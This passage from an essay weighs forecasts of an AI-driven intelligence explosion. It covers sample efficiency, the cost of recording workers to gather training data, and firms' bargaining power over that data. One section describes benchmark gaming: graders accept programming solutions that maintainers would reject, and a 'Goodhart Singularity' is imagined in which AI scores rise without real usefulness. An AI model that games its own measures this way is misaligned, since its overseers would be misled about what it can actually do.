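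The main reason for doubt is the track record. Better data may account for most of what the field calls algorithmic progress, which is one of Reed's objections. Davidson concedes that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a newer study, which he funded, by the Princeton student Jerry Han. It compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that the datasets explained more of the progress in pretraining, which is consistent with Reed's objection.

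Patel thinks this favours automation, because the datasets improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, and machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in anything else. This argument seems right for pretraining, but it applies less clearly to the expert demonstrations and practice environments that companies buy for later training. It also gives little support to Davidson's second premise, because filtering can't supply records of a job that nobody has written down.

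Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion usually extrapolate the fall in computation needed for a given capability. If better data caused much of that fall, the trend is weak evidence of how many accounting tasks a future system will need to learn from. Davidson's case for human-level sample efficiency therefore has to rest on the human example and on the amount of research that automated researchers could do instead. That argument is reasonable but much looser than an extrapolation.

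### The slowdowns Davidson accepts

Davidson dates the start of the explosion from "AI-human parity", the point at which a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. With both, it might progress 10 times as fast as with people alone. He expects the AI systems to still be worse than people at learning from little data at that point, but to make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge.

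Much of that knowledge comes from the mass of human writing about current techniques. No such writing will exist for techniques that AI invents, so models could fall behind people again on those. Davidson calls the resources needed to fix this a "paradigm tax". A company could address the problem by generating many varied examples of each new technique, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less well from purely synthetic data than from a mixture that includes human writing.

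Data quality causes a related problem. So far, developers have improved their data by filtering out bad examples or paying experts, which moves it closer to the best human work. Beyond that level there is no human work to copy, so AI systems would have to think for longer to write better demonstrations than any they had seen, or set themselves harder problems than existing software provides. Davidson thinks this is feasible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

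He would be surprised if these slowdowns made the explosion take more than twice as long. He also doesn't think they would stop it from accelerating, because they should slow each step by about the same proportion. Suppose that, without them, four successive advances would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months.

| Advance | No handicap | Each takes 50% longer | Handicap doubles each time (2×, 4×, 8×, 16×) |
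|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Second | 6 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| Third | 3 months | 4.5 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 2.3 months | 24 months |

If the handicap stays constant, each advance still takes half as long as the one before, but if it doubles with each advance, the acceleration disappears. The handicap could grow if each new technique built on earlier ones that people had never written about, leaving models with less and less human text to learn from. It could also disappear once AI systems learn as efficiently as people do, since a single good paper would then be enough to teach them a technique. Davidson expects that to happen late in the explosion. Nobody has measurements that would show which is more likely.

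Davidson also mentions a limit that he attributes to computing power instead of data. Some improvements only help when developers train larger models on more data, and the amount of hardware would hardly grow during a fast intelligence explosion. He says this could very plausibly prevent the explosion altogether, and claims only that a shortage of data won't prevent it.

### Could the researchers tell a better learner from a worse one?

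Reed doubts that automated researchers without real problems to test on could tell which of two learning algorithms would learn nursing or sales from fewer examples. He notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, so a model's score can rise without its work becoming more useful. He calls the likely result a "Goodhart Singularity", in which the AI seems to approach superintelligence on its own tests but disappoints everyone outside the lab. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

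Davidson's reply is the test described in the previous section, in which developers try each new algorithm on unfamiliar digital tasks and a few real ones. Patel faced the same objection from Cindy Wu, who wrote that most of the work in building general AI lies in defining measures that a system can't game. Patel offers several measures that he thinks would survive any change of paradigm:

- how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen;
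- how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game;
- how many open mathematics problems it solves;
- whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

Of these tests, only the unfamiliar video game measures sample efficiency directly. Text prediction can be measured precisely, but it has improved for years while sample efficiency, as Patel himself said in June, may hardly have changed. Open mathematics problems measure what a system can do after any amount of training. Passing the general relativity test would be impressive, but the learner would first have to reinvent two centuries of physics and mathematics. Nearly every candidate would score zero, so the test couldn't rank them.

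However, success at games may not mean that AI is close to automating jobs. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil expects AI systems within a year that can beat any video game sold on Steam, the main online games shop, but his median date for full automation is 2040. Beating a game is also easier than learning it quickly. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

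Reed's objection is strongest against a data centre cut off from the world, which Davidson isn't proposing. An AI company has its own accounts, contracts and customer complaints, and Reed accepts that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for programming and for some marketing, communications and legal work. To choose between two learners, the researchers only have to rank them correctly on jobs for which they have good records. They don't need a perfect grader for every future job. They would still lack evidence about work unlike anything an AI company does, since results on a few in-house office tasks provide very little evidence about nursing, for example.

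Real-world testing can also be slow. According to Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as a case study. Developers improved the cars through repeated rounds of practice, somewhat as AlphaZero improved, but this has taken decades instead of hours because safety and practical problems slow each round. Someone might reply that the cars used methods that needed a lot of data, and that a system able to learn from as little practice as a teenager would need far fewer miles.

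That answer deals with learning to drive but not with proving that the car is safe. If an employer will tolerate a serious error rate of $p$, the number of error-free cases $n$ needed to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

To be reasonably confident that a system makes no more than one serious error in 10,000 cases, an employer would need to see about 30,000 cases without one. A better learning algorithm doesn't reduce this number. Employers don't ask a newly qualified accountant to process 30,000 invoices flawlessly, because they know roughly how people with that qualification behave, but they would have no such experience with a new kind of AI system.

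### Records that don't exist yet

Reed's main objection is that even if the automated researchers did find an excellent learner, it would have nothing to learn from. For most jobs, he says, the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice, but no step-by-step record of anyone doing the work. Programming is the exception, because code is the work itself. Training a model for other jobs on what the internet holds is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

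To show how much this matters, he asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level without it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks most other jobs lack a comparable source of data today. Even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency doesn't help if there are no examples to learn from.

Davidson agrees that the records are missing. The disagreement is over how quickly AI companies could get them.

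Simulation would be the fastest way, since it could happen inside the data centre. Transformer describes the sceptics' worry as a catch-22, in which models don't understand messy workplaces well enough to simulate them, and won't until they have data from those workplaces. Reed goes further, arguing that some of the data doesn't exist before the product reaches the market, because nobody knows what customers will want until they choose. He traces this argument to the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, and compares the problem to one he has with the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks planning every round of a 12-hour game, and the plan is useless within about five minutes because the other players do something else.

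This is a good argument against learning a business entirely in simulation. It doesn't show that a machine would need more real experience than a person, because a new shopkeeper can't predict the customers either and learns from the first few weeks of sales. Simulation could still teach the parts of the job that don't depend on other people's choices, though nobody can say how much would be left to learn on the job. Reed adds, crediting Herbie Bradley, that jobs may change as AI takes over parts of them, so old records stop matching the work that remains.

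The other way is to record people at work. Reed told Transformer he suspects that if every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, it would take months to collect enough data to start. He also suspects that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take even longer. These delays could add several years to the process. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, says that recordings of experts are likely to be too unstructured for current training methods.

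Davidson answers that nobody would still be using current methods by then. People learn from messy experience, and an AI that learns as well as people do could too. The recording plan therefore depends on the premise about sample efficiency, and we can work out how much it needs.

### A thousand people for four months

Davidson proposes that for each job, 1,000 people record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months. He says this would give AI 300 years of experience, though the total is closer to 333. If a person learns the job in a two-year apprenticeship, the recordings would contain as much working time as about 167 apprenticeships.

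In general, if a person needs $a$ years to learn the job, a system needs $k$ times as much experience, and the recording lasts $t$ years, the number of people to record is

$$N=\frac{k\,a}{t}.$$

The table uses a two-year apprenticeship.

| Experience the system needs, compared with a person | People to record for four months | Time needed with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | Less than a day |
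| 10 times | 60 | 1 week |
| 100 times | 600 | 2.4 months |
| 167 times | 1,000 | 4 months |
| 1,000 times | 6,000 | 2 years |
| 10,000 times | 60,000 | 20 years |

The plan therefore works even if the system learns much less efficiently than Davidson predicts. It succeeds if the system needs up to 167 times as much data as a person, and fails at 1,000 times. The BabyLM organisers estimated a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 for language. Nobody knows the ratio for bookkeeping or nursing, but if it were 1,000, a sixfold improvement in sample efficiency would be enough.

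The same arithmetic explains much of the difference between Davidson's and Reed's estimates. Davidson's 333 person-years is about 670,000 hours, at 2,000 working hours a year. Reed guessed that recreating the internet's programming data would take at least 10 billion hours, or about 15,000 times as much. Reed's figure describes the data that today's AI systems were trained on, while Davidson's assumes that the problem of sample efficiency has been solved.

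Companies that already spend billions of dollars a year on data could plausibly pay to record people doing a wide range of jobs. Covering 1,000 common jobs would mean recording a million people, which would cost $10 billion if each received an extra $30,000 a year, pro rata. Even if a system needed 1,000 times as much data as a person, companies could record 6,000 people per job for about $60 billion, as long as that many people do the job and agree to take part.

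But an hour of video of someone else's work teaches less than an hour of apprenticeship. Apprentices try things, make mistakes and hear what they did wrong. A recording of an expert shows none of the mistakes a beginner would make, so it doesn't show how to recover from them. It also leaves out most of the expert's reasoning, unless the expert narrates it. Some of the training would probably have to be supervised practice in real workplaces, which is close to the deployment that Reed says can't be skipped.

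Recording many people at once also changes which experiences the data contain. If something happens once in every 50 years of work, 333 person-years will include about seven cases, whereas a two-year apprentice would have only a 4% chance of seeing one. But no recording lasts longer than four months, so recordings of 1,000 managers hiring staff wouldn't show which new employees were still good at their jobs after two years. Recording more people wouldn't fix this, although old company records might.

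### Rare jobs and firms that refuse

The calculation changes when fewer people do the work or fewer employers cooperate. For example, a hypothetical specialist job might have 200 workers spread evenly across 10 firms.

| Who takes part | People recorded | Person-years in four months | Two-year apprenticeships |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common job | 1,000 | 333 | 167 |
| All 10 firms in the specialist field | 200 | 67 | 33 |
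| One of those firms | 20 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| A role that only one person holds | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

With data from all 10 firms, the system would have enough even if it needed 33 times as much as a person, but with data from only one firm it would have to be nearly as efficient as a person. For the role that only one person holds, a system that learned exactly as well as a human apprentice would still need the full two years. Davidson accepts that AI would take longer to learn jobs like this, "shadowing" whoever does the work. More recordings can therefore make up for inefficient learning only in large occupations.

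Davidson's bigger worry is that firms will keep their data to themselves. The way many companies work protects them from competitors, and they would lose that advantage if an AI company trained on their records and sold the resulting model to everyone. He notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Davidson offers two ways round this. The AI company could pay the firm more for its data than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy than to one firm. Or it could train a separate copy of the model that only that firm may use, so the firm would keep its advantage, but in a model instead of its employees. Davidson finds exclusive deals more convincing, though he admits that firms may not trust the AI company, staff may resist training their replacements,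 and managers may be slow. In competitive industries, he expects firms that hold out to give in once a rival has automated.

Exclusive deals help with trust, but they limit each model to one firm's data instead of all 10 firms'. They are only practical if the model learns almost as well as a person. Bargaining power also depends on sample efficiency. If a system could learn the job from 20 people, it would need only one of the 10 firms to agree, and the other nine would gain little by refusing. If it needed all 200, every firm would have a veto and a reason to hold out for more money. Reed thinks data owners have far more power than they realise, and he is probably right if learning stays inefficient.

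### Automating common work without human-like learning

AI companies may be able to automate some of this work without a system that learns from less data. Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that they can automate common tasks profitably with today's wasteful methods. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, because that person could work on only one project at a time, whereas a company trains a model once and uses it in billions of sessions.

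Suppose it costs $100 million to collect the data for a task and train a model on it. That is 10 cents per use for a common task done a billion times, but $10,000 per use for a rare task done 10,000 times, and a human specialist may well be cheaper for the rare task. Cutting the data requirement a hundredfold would hardly affect the business case for the common task, but it would lower the cost of the rare task to $100 per use if costs fell in proportion.

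Jobs also contain both kinds of task. A bookkeeper categorises thousands of ordinary invoices and occasionally has to deal with a supplier that goes bankrupt mid-contract. A model could learn to handle the invoices from bulk data and leave the bankruptcy to a person. Patel thinks the share of such unusual problems depends on the occupation. He said they come up every day in software engineering, and in June he said he would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now.
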